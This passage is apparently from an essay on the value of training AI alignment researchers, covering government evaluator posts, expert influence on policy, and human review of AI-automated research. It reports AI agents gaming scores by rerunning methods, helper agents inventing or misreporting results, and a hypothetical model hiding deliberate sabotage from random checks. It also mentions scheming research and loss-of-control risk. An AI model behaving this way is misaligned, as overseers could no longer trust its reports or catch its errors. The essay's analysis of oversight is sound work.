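| Illinois audits | 6 to 10 companies, with 3 to 10 auditors each | 18 | 100 |
| White House accord | The same auditors do this work, or six companies need 5 more each | 0 | 30 |
| Embedded evaluators | Four organisations send 2 to 5 people each to both OpenAI and Anthropic | 16 | 40 |
| EU AI Office | 10 to 30 of the 40 new posts are technical | 10 | 30 |
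| UK institute | No new technical staff, or £20 million a year for staff costing £150,000 each | 0 | 67 |
| US centre | No new money, or $45 million a year for staff costing $250,000 each | 0 | 90 |
| Total | | 44 | 357 |

If there are about a thousand technical researchers in the field, filling these posts would take between 4% and 36% of them. That is a serious demand on the existing workforce but a weak reason to train thousands more, since about 2,000 people were due to complete research fellowships in 2026 alone. Even at the high estimate, fewer than one in five of that year's fellows would get a post, and most of the posts would already be filled when the next year's fellows arrived.

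Lawfare says very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and NIST reports a severe shortage. This shortage can exist alongside a surplus of trainees because employers lack experienced people who will accept a government salary and meet the rules on nationality, location and security. In Britain, the ordinary security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence, and the highest level usually requires ten. An American who finishes a fellowship in California can't apply for EU government jobs in Brussels.

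Training more people now should produce more experienced evaluators later, but the Illinois audits begin in 2028. Someone who finished a fellowship in late 2026 would have little more than a year's experience by then. For the first round of audits, higher salaries or faster hiring would probably help more than another class of fellows.

### When officials listen to experts

Hiring experts doesn't guarantee that anyone will take their advice. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas proposed an explanation of when officials do. An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts whom policymakers consult when they are unsure what is happening or what their choices will cause. Haas argued that its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim.

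These shared beliefs matter because an official facing an unfamiliar problem often doesn't know what the country's interests are. If every expert the official consults gives the same diagnosis, the government can adopt it. In an earlier study of a plan to clean up the Mediterranean, Haas found that governments supported the plan most strongly where ecologists and marine scientists had gained positions in the administration. This is good evidence that experts can have more influence from a government post than from outside.

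Alignment researchers meet the condition of recognised competence fairly well, at least in Britain, where the government has given them senior posts, a large budget and early access to models. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, advises the British institute and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Almost a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025 with the backing of 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD.

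The report is also the best evidence of whether the experts judge evidence by the same standards. In 2025 they broadly agreed that the AI systems of the time couldn't escape human control and leave no clear way to regain it. But they disagreed widely about the next several years. Some thought such a loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was fairly unlikely but worth attention because it would be so severe.

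Researchers can therefore agree on what a test found while disagreeing about what it implies for a more capable model. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't settle that disagreement, because it fell short of the lasting loss of control described in the report. Someone who expects catastrophe can see it as an early warning, while a skeptic can point out that people stopped it.

The second edition of the report, published in February 2026, warned that a model's results in pre-release tests don't reliably predict how it will behave after release. This is useful for ministers to know, but it limits what testers can tell them about how a new model will behave.

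Alignment researchers fall furthest short of Haas's criterion of a common policy aim. The international report deliberately recommends no particular policy, which helps governments with different politics endorse it. Outside the report, researchers disagree about policy, as Nate Soares and Neel Nanda did over a ban. Haas's theory therefore suggests that officials will listen to these researchers about testing and securing models, where the researchers mostly agree, and much less about how fast AI should develop.

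Haas also distinguished epistemic communities from interest groups by how they respond to contrary evidence. He expected experts to withdraw from the policy debate if new findings undermined their beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would carry on. Alignment researchers will have trouble passing this test in public, because many of their most important claims are about systems that don't exist yet. An official can't easily tell whether they hold those claims out of conviction or because there has been no chance to refute them.

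### Company ties, recruitment and ignored advice

Many of the people who understand frontier models best learned about them at the companies that governments want to check. The British institute's leaders have included people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Other evaluators may hope to work at an AI company later, since the top ones can pay technical staff more than a million dollars a year. An evaluator who expects to apply to Anthropic in two years might hesitate to write a damaging report about it.

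Funding can create similar suspicions even when nobody changes jobs. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny, a senior adviser in the Biden White House, had used a little-known law to bring in staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in the company. Those ties could have biased them, but don't show that they favoured the policies for Anthropic's benefit. People who worry about AI risk may support the same rules as Anthropic because they share its concerns.

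The usual argument for hiring people from AI companies is that a government that refuses to do so will know much less about those companies. It can reduce conflicts of interest by making staff disclose their interests, keeping them away from cases involving former employers, and requiring a gap before they take a job in the industry. The Commission's posts, for example, come with conflict-of-interest rules. But a long gap deters some recruits by making a badly paid job even less attractive.

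Private evaluators are more exposed to pressure from AI companies, which can limit their access or stop using them. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has an incentive to be lenient, like an accountant who wants to keep a client. METR reduces this problem by refusing payment, but its evaluators still need the company's permission to see the model. Government staff with a legal right of access don't need that permission, which is a reason to value the EU's posts highly despite the low pay.

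A second complaint is that these bodies recruit from one ideological camp. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, written in March 2025 before the American centre was renamed, observed that most of the centre's staff came from the people who worry about catastrophic risks and few from those who study bias and misinformation. This may lead a government to test carefully for biological weapons and neglect other harms. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice worries that treating model safety as a national security matter will overshadow privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

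Dean Ball, who wrote the same newsletter and later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, gives the best reply. He did not want to defend the previous administration's idea of AI safety, but he still thought the government should keep the institute and increase its funding. The government needed to know whether models could help people cause catastrophic harm, and without the institute it would have to rebuild the ability to find out. Testers with different politics can rerun the same test and compare results. They are more likely to disagree about which tests to run, and a mixed staff would help with that choice. The EU's call for technologists asks for social scientists and economists as well as alignment specialists, so it should produce a broader group than most research fellowships do.

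The third objection, that governments have advice and ignore it, is the hardest to answer in the United States. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead the American centre, but he was gone within days. Burns had done alignment research at OpenAI, including work on how a weak supervisor could train a stronger model, before joining Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relayed a *Washington Post* report that the White House had removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. The department said it had decided to go in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

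His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. That month the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate software vulnerability reports across the government, and the centre wasn't taking part, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. By August Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety findings, and in November the centre still had no permanent head.

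In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move closer to the people who make decisions about AI. Some observers think this could bring the centre more prominence and money, while others fear that the White House will alter or suppress its findings. Both could happen, because advisers who work near the president are easier to consult and to silence.

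Britain has treated its experts better, but they can't stop a release either. The institute tests models because companies let it, and the government's September 2026 update on AI policy listed no bill on frontier AI. The institute's advice has visibly affected budgets and research grants, and perhaps the companies' safeguards. In the United States, another hundred trained evaluators would have helped a government that wanted them, but they wouldn't have kept Burns in his post or got the centre's reports published.

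## Directing and checking research done by AI

Government testers examine models that a company has already built. AI companies may soon need similar judgement much earlier, because they want to automate the alignment research that makes later models safe. Some argue that if AI systems start to produce this research in bulk, companies will need experienced researchers to tell which results to trust. On this view, it makes sense to train those researchers now, even if their own papers achieve little.

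Suppose a company worries that its models lie under pressure. Somebody has to decide that this problem deserves attention before others, then turn it into a task by choosing tests that show whether a model has become more honest. After AI systems have tried hundreds of fixes, somebody has to check that the best ones work, combine them with fixes for other problems, and decide whether to use them in a model that millions of people will rely on. The case for a large workforce depends on how much of this work people still have to do, and for how long.

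### Where AI researchers already do well

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI systems could fix ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattery and following disguised harmful requests. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model with it, and saw the model's score on three to five public tests before trying again. The agents shared their results and could extend one another's code.

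The agents made progress on all ten faults. The top-scoring method for each fault also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method. They had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

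But the human researchers never got to test their ideas and improve them based on the scores. So the comparison is between a person's first attempt and the best of roughly 150 attempts by the agents, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues say that it isn't a direct comparison.

In another experiment, they started 30 new runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents in 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. On problems like these, an experienced researcher's opinion about where to start seems to add little.

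A careful reader of the results can still notice patterns that a pass-or-fail check misses. The agents' methods had to pass a check for damage to the model's general abilities. On a test of following instructions, the score fell for all ten of the chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. All ten passed anyway, because the test had too few questions to distinguish a drop of less than about 11 points from chance. But if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in 1,024 times. The true chance is somewhat higher because several faults shared a starting model, but the damage is probably real. Chen and colleagues report the drops and say that the check only rules out a collapse.

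### Where they fail

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers, with no score to improve. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed in kind. The agents, which also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference. One got 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

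The agents did all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those the human authors had started with. But they gave up on those hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data and never started over. In one run, the agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original question, called this "a huge leap". Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

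AI reviewers noticed many of the same weaknesses as the human graders, but they listed fatal weaknesses alongside trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents' own review system never accepted a draft, but the two papers were both bad, so it's unclear whether the system recognises bad research or just rejects everything.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some leading members of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. When they repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in much the same way. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

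Both studies used the same model, so the tasks probably explain most of the difference. The agents did well when they could track their progress with a score, and badly when they had to judge for themselves whether an approach was worth continuing. Much of the research that would matter most for very capable systems, such as getting a model to report what it knows, requires that kind of judgment.

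### Which steps still need people

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company's staff still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents wrote.

Specifying the task also takes human work. Chen and colleagues picked the ten faults, and before accepting a test they read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses themselves. The choice of tests mattered because when the agents had only one test to improve on, their gains didn't carry over to others. If nobody has noticed a fault, there is no test for it, so the agents can't work on it.

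Agents also often need help during a task. OpenAI found that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The figure covers all of OpenAI's research, including work on making models more powerful, and an AI system did the classifying. An intervention might be anything from rescuing a failing experiment to telling the agent to carry on.

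AI systems can do some of the checking. In the study of ten faults, an AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods. In most of these cases, the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In the study of open-ended research, the team found five cases of helper agents inventing or misreporting results, and the main agent had caught all five. These results are encouraging, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid getting caught. The monitor also ran on the same model as the agents it was watching, so it might share their blind spots.

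Combining results is becoming partly automatic. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 fix all ten faults together in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and rejected any solution that made one fault much worse. After about 60 hours, the repaired model scored 65% on a set of simulated audits, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet had been trying to raise the score on those same audits, so the result probably overstates how well the fixes would work elsewhere.

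A method that works in an experiment may not work in a product. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported that agents had beaten human researchers at training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. According to the headline of The Decoder's report, the results then vanished in production. Someone had to try the method on a production model to find this out.

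So people matter most when a company is deciding what to work on and what to trust, and throughout any project that has no reliable score. Only a few people can set a company's priorities, so if a large workforce is useful here, it is mainly for checking.

### Why doing research helps people judge it

It isn't obvious that a good judge of research has to have done any. Economists came across a similar question when they asked why companies spend money on research that they could copy from others. In Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, the answer is that companies do research partly in order to learn from other people's. The model is

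*zᵢ = Mᵢ + γᵢ(θ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Mⱼ + T)*

Here *zᵢ* is what company *i* adds to its knowledge, and *Mᵢ* is its own research. *Σⱼ≠ᵢ Mⱼ* is the total research of the other companies in the industry, and *θ* is the share of that research that leaks out, from 0 to 1. *T* is knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities. *γᵢ* is the fraction of the leaked research and *T* that company *i* can absorb, also from 0 to 1, and it rises with *Mᵢ*. A company that does no research of its own may therefore learn little from research done elsewhere.

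Research by AI systems can be treated as part of *T*. Suppose one group does 10 units of research and can absorb 30% of outside knowledge, while another does 2 units and can absorb 5%, and nothing leaks from rivals (*θ* = 0). If *T* is 100, the first group gains 10 + 30 = 40 units and the second gains 2 + 5 = 7. If AI systems raise *T* to 1,000, the first gains 310 and the second 52. The first group's own research still adds only 10 units, but its ability to use outside research now adds 300 instead of 30.

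In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) named this ability and drew on psychology to explain it. People learn new things by connecting them to what they already know. For example, students who had learned the programming language Pascal picked up LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. People need a lot of practice on one kind of problem before it helps them with the next.

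This supports training people early. A company can't simply buy the ability when it needs it, because new technical staff take a long time to learn how the company works. It also can't rely on one or two experts to interpret outside research if nobody else understands what they report. And a company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may no longer recognise important advances, which Cohen and Levinthal called "lockout".

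But their argument also suggests that experience would stop mattering if anyone could absorb outside knowledge without special expertise, because a company's own research would then add nothing to its ability to learn. AI systems that explained their work clearly could bring that about. Chen and colleagues made their agents write a short paper on every method before testing it for this reason. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied explained their work much less clearly. Their first drafts were so hard to follow that the team asked for a rewrite, and one grader still found the result dense enough to obscure what the agent had done.

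Experience can also go out of date. When calculators changed from mechanical to electronic, some established manufacturers left the industry because their old expertise no longer helped. Agents could similarly make obsolete much of the skill someone has gained from five years of designing training methods by hand. The ability to spot a badly designed experiment should last longer.

The economists' formula also treats everything outside the company as knowledge, but much of what AI systems produce may be wrong. If people have to read the results one at a time, *γᵢ* can't stay at 30% while *T* grows tenfold.

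### An invented example of reviewing

Suppose AI systems produce 500 results a month and only a fifth of them, or 100, are sound. A company has 40 reviewers, each of whom can check four results a month. They check 160 and leave 340 unread. If the 160 are a fair sample, 32 of them are sound and 128 are not.

Skilled reviewers accept 90% of the sound results and 10% of the unsound ones. That comes to about 29 sound results and 13 unsound ones, so 69% of what they accept is sound. Less skilled reviewers accept 60% of the sound results and 40% of the unsound ones, or about 19 sound results and 51 unsound ones. Only 27% of what they accept is sound, which is barely better than the 20% they would get by picking results at random.

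The company could read everything if it had 125 reviewers:

| Reviewers | Results checked | Sound results accepted | Unsound results accepted | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 skilled | 160 | 29 | 13 | 69% |
| 40 less skilled | 160 | 19 | 51 | 27% |
| 125 skilled | 500 | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| 125 less skilled | 500 | 60 | 160 | 27% |

Hiring more reviewers helps only if they can tell sound research from unsound. Additional skilled reviewers give the company more good research to use. Additional less skilled reviewers do too, but they also lead it to believe another 109 unsound results, some of which may end up in a model.

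A company with few skilled reviewers might do better to have them review fewer results and check the accepted ones twice. If a second skilled reviewer rechecks everything the first accepts, 40 reviewers can get through about 127 results instead of 160. They accept about 21 sound results and one unsound one, so 95% of what they accept is sound. Losing eight sound results to avoid twelve unsound ones seems worthwhile for a change to a very powerful model. The calculation assumes that the two reviewers make different mistakes, which is less likely if they trained in the same programme and learned to look for the same things.

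Checking four results a month seems reasonable, since Kirgis and colleagues found that an expert took days to grade one paper in depth. Reviewers who skimmed would check more results, but the skilled ones would presumably lose some of their advantage over the less skilled.

### What happens when output outruns the reviewers

Software companies have already run into this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of code changes per engineer using AI. By April 2026 it had nearly done so. Proposed changes had grown to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

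The reviewers didn't keep up. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about as many changes as before but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

This apparently did little immediate damage. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the old reviewing had been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers were good at it. But these measures only include mistakes that somebody notices soon afterwards. He and his colleagues warn that the measures miss many defects and later maintenance problems. In alignment research, a mistake might stay hidden until a company uses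 the method on a much more capable model.

Using AI to review code may not solve the problem either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews with developers, found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up with AI-written code. Its correlations can't establish causation, and teams with too much to review may be the most inclined to adopt AI reviewers. But 89% of developers said they check whether the AI's comments are valid, which adds to what they have to review.

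The same thing seems to be happening at AI companies. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also analyzed leading open-source AI projects and found that the amount of code was growing while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. They argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any single piece becomes too hard for an expert to understand.

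As a remedy, they propose that an independent auditor choose a piece of research and ask those responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. If nobody on the team could explain some important part of it, work on it would stop until someone could. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance scheme for frontier AI that requires anything like this. A company that adopted the idea would need more people who understand alignment research, because it couldn't proceed without them. At present, a shortage of reviewers doesn't automatically create jobs for them, because a busy company can approve more work while reading less of it, as the software company did.

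### Whether newcomers will always lag behind

The strongest objection to training more reviewers comes from a participant in the discussion under Bergal's post, who guessed that perhaps half of next year's newcomers will never catch up with AI systems as researchers. By the time they have learned what today's systems can do, the systems will have improved. The participant expected AI to outdo the top human experts in 2028 and would already give less priority to programmes for beginners.

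Besides replying that most of the impact lies outside research, people gave two other answers. One was that capacity-building attracts very able people who already use AI to improve their skills, and who don't need five years' experience to contribute because the models can fill in the gaps. The participant who had raised the objection agreed about the five years but thought newcomers would soon need some minimum understanding of AI safety. Without it, their job would be to manage a group of AI agents, and another agent could do that.

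The other answer came from someone with experience of these programmes, who said that people, including some university students, often start doing useful work less than a year after first getting involved. If so, most programmes would be worthwhile even if very powerful AI were close, except perhaps those for school pupils.

Nobody gave evidence for the figure of one half, and even if it is right, it doesn't make training pointless. If a programme can't tell in advance who will keep up, it has to train two people to get one who does, which doubles the cost. That is a good reason to select more carefully, but it would rule out only programmes that were already barely worth the money.

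People who are worse than an AI system at research can still be useful for checking its work, because in many fields it is easier to recognise a good answer than to find one. Within hours, the agents found better training methods than 28 experienced researchers, but they relied on people to choose tests that measured the right thing.

This is least true of research that has no score. The people who judged the two AI-written papers had spent months on the same questions. A newcomer who has never worked through such a question is probably closer to the less skilled reviewer in the example, and a programme that produces many such reviewers could make things worse.

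AI may also make it harder to become a good reviewer. Newcomers often learn judgement by running experiments for someone more senior, which agents can now do by themselves. Relying on models to fill in the gaps can also weaken learning. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they weren't significantly faster on average. People who want to check AI research later may first have to do some research without AI.

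### How long human reviewers could matter

OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) described this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. In September 2026, the company said that, by its own measurements, it had met its previous goal of an automated "research intern" on time. If it also meets the 2028 goal, someone who joins a training programme in early 2027 will have about a year's experience when the system arrives.

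Human reviewers would still be needed on that day. OpenAI says it wants the system to work under human supervision, and a system that sets its own questions would also produce more work to check. The need for human reviewers could end if AI reviewers became good enough and people found a convincing way to show it. It could also end if the research became too difficult for people to follow, because their approval would then mean nothing, even though the danger would remain.

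Before either happens, better AI would reduce the gain from reviewing. Suppose that four-fifths of the AI's results in the earlier example are sound, instead of one-fifth. If a company accepts everything unread, 80% of the results it accepts are sound. Less skilled reviewers raise this to 86%, and skilled ones to 97%. The company might prefer to save the money it would spend on reviewers, unless a single bad result could do enormous harm.

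Output would probably grow too. At 5,000 results a month, reading everything would take 1,250 reviewers, more than the roughly one thousand technical researchers in the whole field. The original 40 could read only 160 results, or about 3%. If they chose those at random and the AI had deliberately sabotaged 1% of its results, they would still have about an 80% chance of reading at least one sabotaged result. The company would then depend on whoever read it to notice the sabotage, which the model would presumably have tried to hide by making the result look sound.

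Random checks of this kind require exceptional reviewers, but not many of them. Human judgement could therefore matter a great deal in 2028 even if most people who enter the field in 2027 contribute little of it. The best candidates may be experienced researchers already in the field, so a company could gain more from freeing them to review than from training beginners.

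## Whether these effects depend on good research

If the critics are right that most alignment research is useless, the workforce could still have some of its indirect effects but lose others. For example, checking AI-written research takes skill, but signing a petition may only take a job at the right company. Separating four meanings of a researcher's "quality" helps show which effects would remain.

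Suppose a researcher called Maya spends two years on a method for catching models that lie, and the method fails. Her judgment may still be excellent, because she has learned how a lie detector can look accurate when it is detecting something else, such as the length of the answer. Her reputation depends on what other people believe about her, so it could be high if her paper became popular before anyone noticed the flaw. She also gains standing from the field's best work. If another team's method catches a dangerous model, ministers may become more willing to talk to Maya too.

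The MATS fellowship already tries to measure some of these separately. It scores applicants' publication records and also has a test of "research taste", roughly a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that about 394 of the roughly 600 people who reached the last stage of selection for experimental work in summer 2026 took the test.

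### The case that quality is unnecessary

A signature counts no matter who gives it. The 1,386 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" didn't have to show they had written a good paper, and most weren't alignment researchers.

A worried employee can also inform colleagues without publishing anything. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack is public, so a product manager who has read it can explain over lunch what went wrong. The manager has to understand the report and describe it honestly, but doesn't have to do original research.

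Bad research might even strengthen the case for caution. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who generally didn't think that current research was on track to solve alignment. Roughly two-thirds seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. The survey recruited people through a post on the web forum LessWrong, so the true share among alignment researchers may be different. But these respondents clearly didn't need confidence in their field's work to want more time, and some presumably wanted it because they lacked that confidence.

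This is a good argument, but outsiders learn something from a failure only if the people who failed might have succeeded. If the world's best mathematicians can't prove a theorem, it is probably hard to prove, but nobody learns much when a class of first-year students can't prove it. A field that asks for more time because alignment is difficult therefore needs at least some members whom outsiders recognise as very able.

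In an online argument, one critic of current methods said that several popular kinds of alignment research were basically useless for making much smarter AI safe, but conceded that they might be valuable as "propaganda" when they showed models doing frightening things. That would work only as long as the demonstrations held up to scrutiny. If a skeptic showed that the researchers had practically told the model to misbehave, people would find the next demonstration less convincing.

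### What each effect needs

| Indirect effect | Own results | Judgment | Reputation | Standing of the field's best work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence inside companies | For testers | Yes | For advisers | Little |
| Governance expertise | No | Yes | To get hired or consulted | Yes |
| Absorbing automated research | No | More than anything else | A little | No |
| Constituency for caution | No | For whoever writes the demands | For a few members | Yes |

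Inside a company, testers need good results of their own. OpenAI's staff had grounds to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because they had measured its behaviour. Executives will soon stop listening to a tester who keeps raising false alarms. Someone who proposes a safeguard needs it to work, but that is mostly engineering and may never lead to a paper. Advisers rely more on reputation, because an executive can seldom check a technical argument and has to decide whether to trust the person making it. They all need good judgment about which problems are worth a fight. The field's standing matters less, since colleagues can form their own opinion of someone they work with every day.

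Influence inside companies also depends on abilities unrelated to research. Buck Shlegeris accepted that some of his ten insiders would need political savvy. Alignment researchers themselves don't think that intelligence is enough. Those surveyed by Berg and colleagues overestimated by about 2.5 times how much their community valued high intelligence, and underestimated how much it valued hard work, collaboration and people skills.

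A government evaluator mostly needs judgment, for example to notice that a model got the right answer by cheating. Geoffrey Irving could recognise a promising proposal about AI debate because he had worked on the problem, and that ability would have been useful to the British government even if debate never works. Officials consult experts because of their reputation. The field's reputation also matters more in government than inside a company, because an official who can't assess an individual expert will probably judge them by their opinion of the whole field.

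Absorbing research done by AI depends most on reviewers' judgment. A reviewer whose own papers led nowhere can still be very good at finding mistakes in other people's papers, but one with poor judgment may do harm by approving unsound work. A reviewer's reputation is useful only for getting managers to act on rejections. Public opinion of alignment research makes no difference, because it doesn't affect whether a result is flawed.

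Most members of a constituency for caution need none of these things. A few well-known names can encourage hesitant people to join, and the people who draft the demands need enough judgment to ask for something that would help. But a politician who has never heard of most of the signatories will ask whether the people who study this danger know what they're talking about. The answer depends on the field's best-known work, which most of the signatories didn't produce.

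So judgment matters in almost all of these jobs, but a researcher's own results are essential in only a few. The claim that most alignment papers are useless weakens the indirect case less than it first seems to, unless useless research also produces people with poor judgment.

### Whether poor researchers get fewer chances to have influence

Someone whose research results don't matter in themselves might still need good ones to advance. This was the objection raised under Asya Bergal's post, that mentors have little reason to work with people who can't contribute.

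Former MATS fellows' accounts of how the programme affected their careers give some support for this. MATS reported that in a 2025 survey, 32 credited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Résumés, connections and references were named 75 times in total, more than twice as often as skills. However, a mentor is unlikely to write an enthusiastic reference for someone whose experiments never worked.

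Bergal's post describes one person who needed technical ability to reach a job in which he doesn't do research, and another who gained influence without it. Max Nadeau learned practical machine learning at university, which led to a job teaching a technical course run by Redwood Research, then an internship there, and later a job at Coefficient Giving, where he helps fund technical AI safety. Rachel Weinberg took a semester off to study AI safety, decided that research didn't interest her, and later founded The Curve, a conference about AI. Bergal chose people she thought were doing valuable work, so her examples can't show how many others tried either route and failed.

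Research ability matters much less in policy and communications, as both sides in that exchange agreed. A congressional aide with a vote the next morning wants a clear, accurate answer and doesn't care whether the person giving it could help with an experiment. But research ability does matter for government posts that involve testing models, because the employer needs someone who can run the tests.

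Some of the disadvantage may also come from what people in the field value rather than from what its jobs require. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the communities behind AI safety have generally rewarded "lone genius" technical work more than building companies or coordinating people. If so, a talented organiser might get too few chances because senior people are looking for the wrong thing, and teaching the organiser to write better papers would be a laborious way around the problem.

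### How weak entrants could damage what strong ones built

Poor researchers can also make things worse for good ones. Consider an invented example. An official can't tell a competent AI expert from an incompetent one, so she picks three from the field at random and follows the majority. If a share *p* of the field is competent, the chance that at least two of her three advisers are competent is

*p³ + 3p²(1 − p)*

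At *p* = 0.8 this is 0.512 + 0.384, or about 90%. At *p* = 0.5 it is exactly 50%.

If the field starts with 80 competent people and 20 incompetent ones, adding 60 incompetent newcomers lowers the competent share from 80% to 50%. The 80 competent experts know as much as before, but an official who consults someone in the field at random now gets good advice half the time instead of eight times in ten. Asking more people doesn't solve this. A random panel of five would have a competent majority 94% of the time in the original field, but only 50% of the time in the enlarged one.

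Even a fairly good group of newcomers can lower her chances. Suppose half of the 60 are competent. Then 110 of the field's 160 people are competent, or 69%, and a panel of three has a competent majority about 77% of the time. This official is worse off even though the country has 30 more experts who could help.

Real officials ask people they know, or the person who wrote the report on their desk, rather than choosing at random. This protects them if well-known people are usually the competent ones, but makes matters worse if confident, quotable people get more attention than careful ones.

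A dispute in Washington in 2023 shows how one piece of research can cause problems for a wider group. NIST was planning to give research grants through its new AI safety institute, and leaders of the House science committee wrote to it with concerns about the quality of the field's research. *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023) reported that the letter's footnotes cited a report on AI and biological risks from the research organisation RAND as a troubling example of work that had failed peer review. RAND replied that the committee had misrepresented the report, and that it had gone through the same quality checks as all RAND reports, including peer review.

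The lasting damage seems to have been small. Jay Obernolte, who signed the letter, later led the effort to give the renamed institute a permanent basis in law. In 2026 the same committee passed a group of AI bills, including a Workforce for AI Trust Act, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. The lawmakers evidently doubted some of the research but still thought government should be able to test AI.

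Other scientists may be less forgiving. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported that some language-processing researchers were frustrated that newcomers to interpretability often "reinvent" existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. It also described a critique of research on "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers. The critics compared this research to experiments 50 years ago that tried to teach language to apes, and worried that a close-knit group expecting to find dangerous behaviour will read too much into what it sees.

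That comparison doesn't show that the scheming results are wrong, and the critics took the risk seriously. But someone who wants to ignore a sound result can now point to the weak ones. Newcomers aren't the only people responsible, since confirmation bias also affects experienced researchers, whose mistakes get more attention.

Weak entrants can also take up strong researchers' time. In an older argument about whether alignment should grow to 10,000 researchers, one participant said that many of the people most likely to make progress were busy dealing with newcomers, and that top researchers often complained that their surroundings had become worse for intellectual work. Another participant replied that 10,000 people could work in hundreds of separate organisations and try more approaches. Spread out like that, they wouldn't all get in each other's way, but somebody would still have to train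 them, and in 2026 the obvious candidates are the same experienced researchers whom companies need to check the work of AI systems.

### What hiring, credentials and peer review can prevent

The official in the example does much better if somebody can screen the experts for her. Suppose her field has 80 competent people and 80 incompetent ones, and an adviser approves 90% of the competent people and 20% of the others. That leaves 72 competent people and 16 incompetent ones, and three chosen from this list have a competent majority about 91% of the time. If the adviser instead approves 60% of the incompetent people, the figure is only 65%. The first good technical hire in a government office is therefore valuable partly because they can help choose the people the office hires or consults next.

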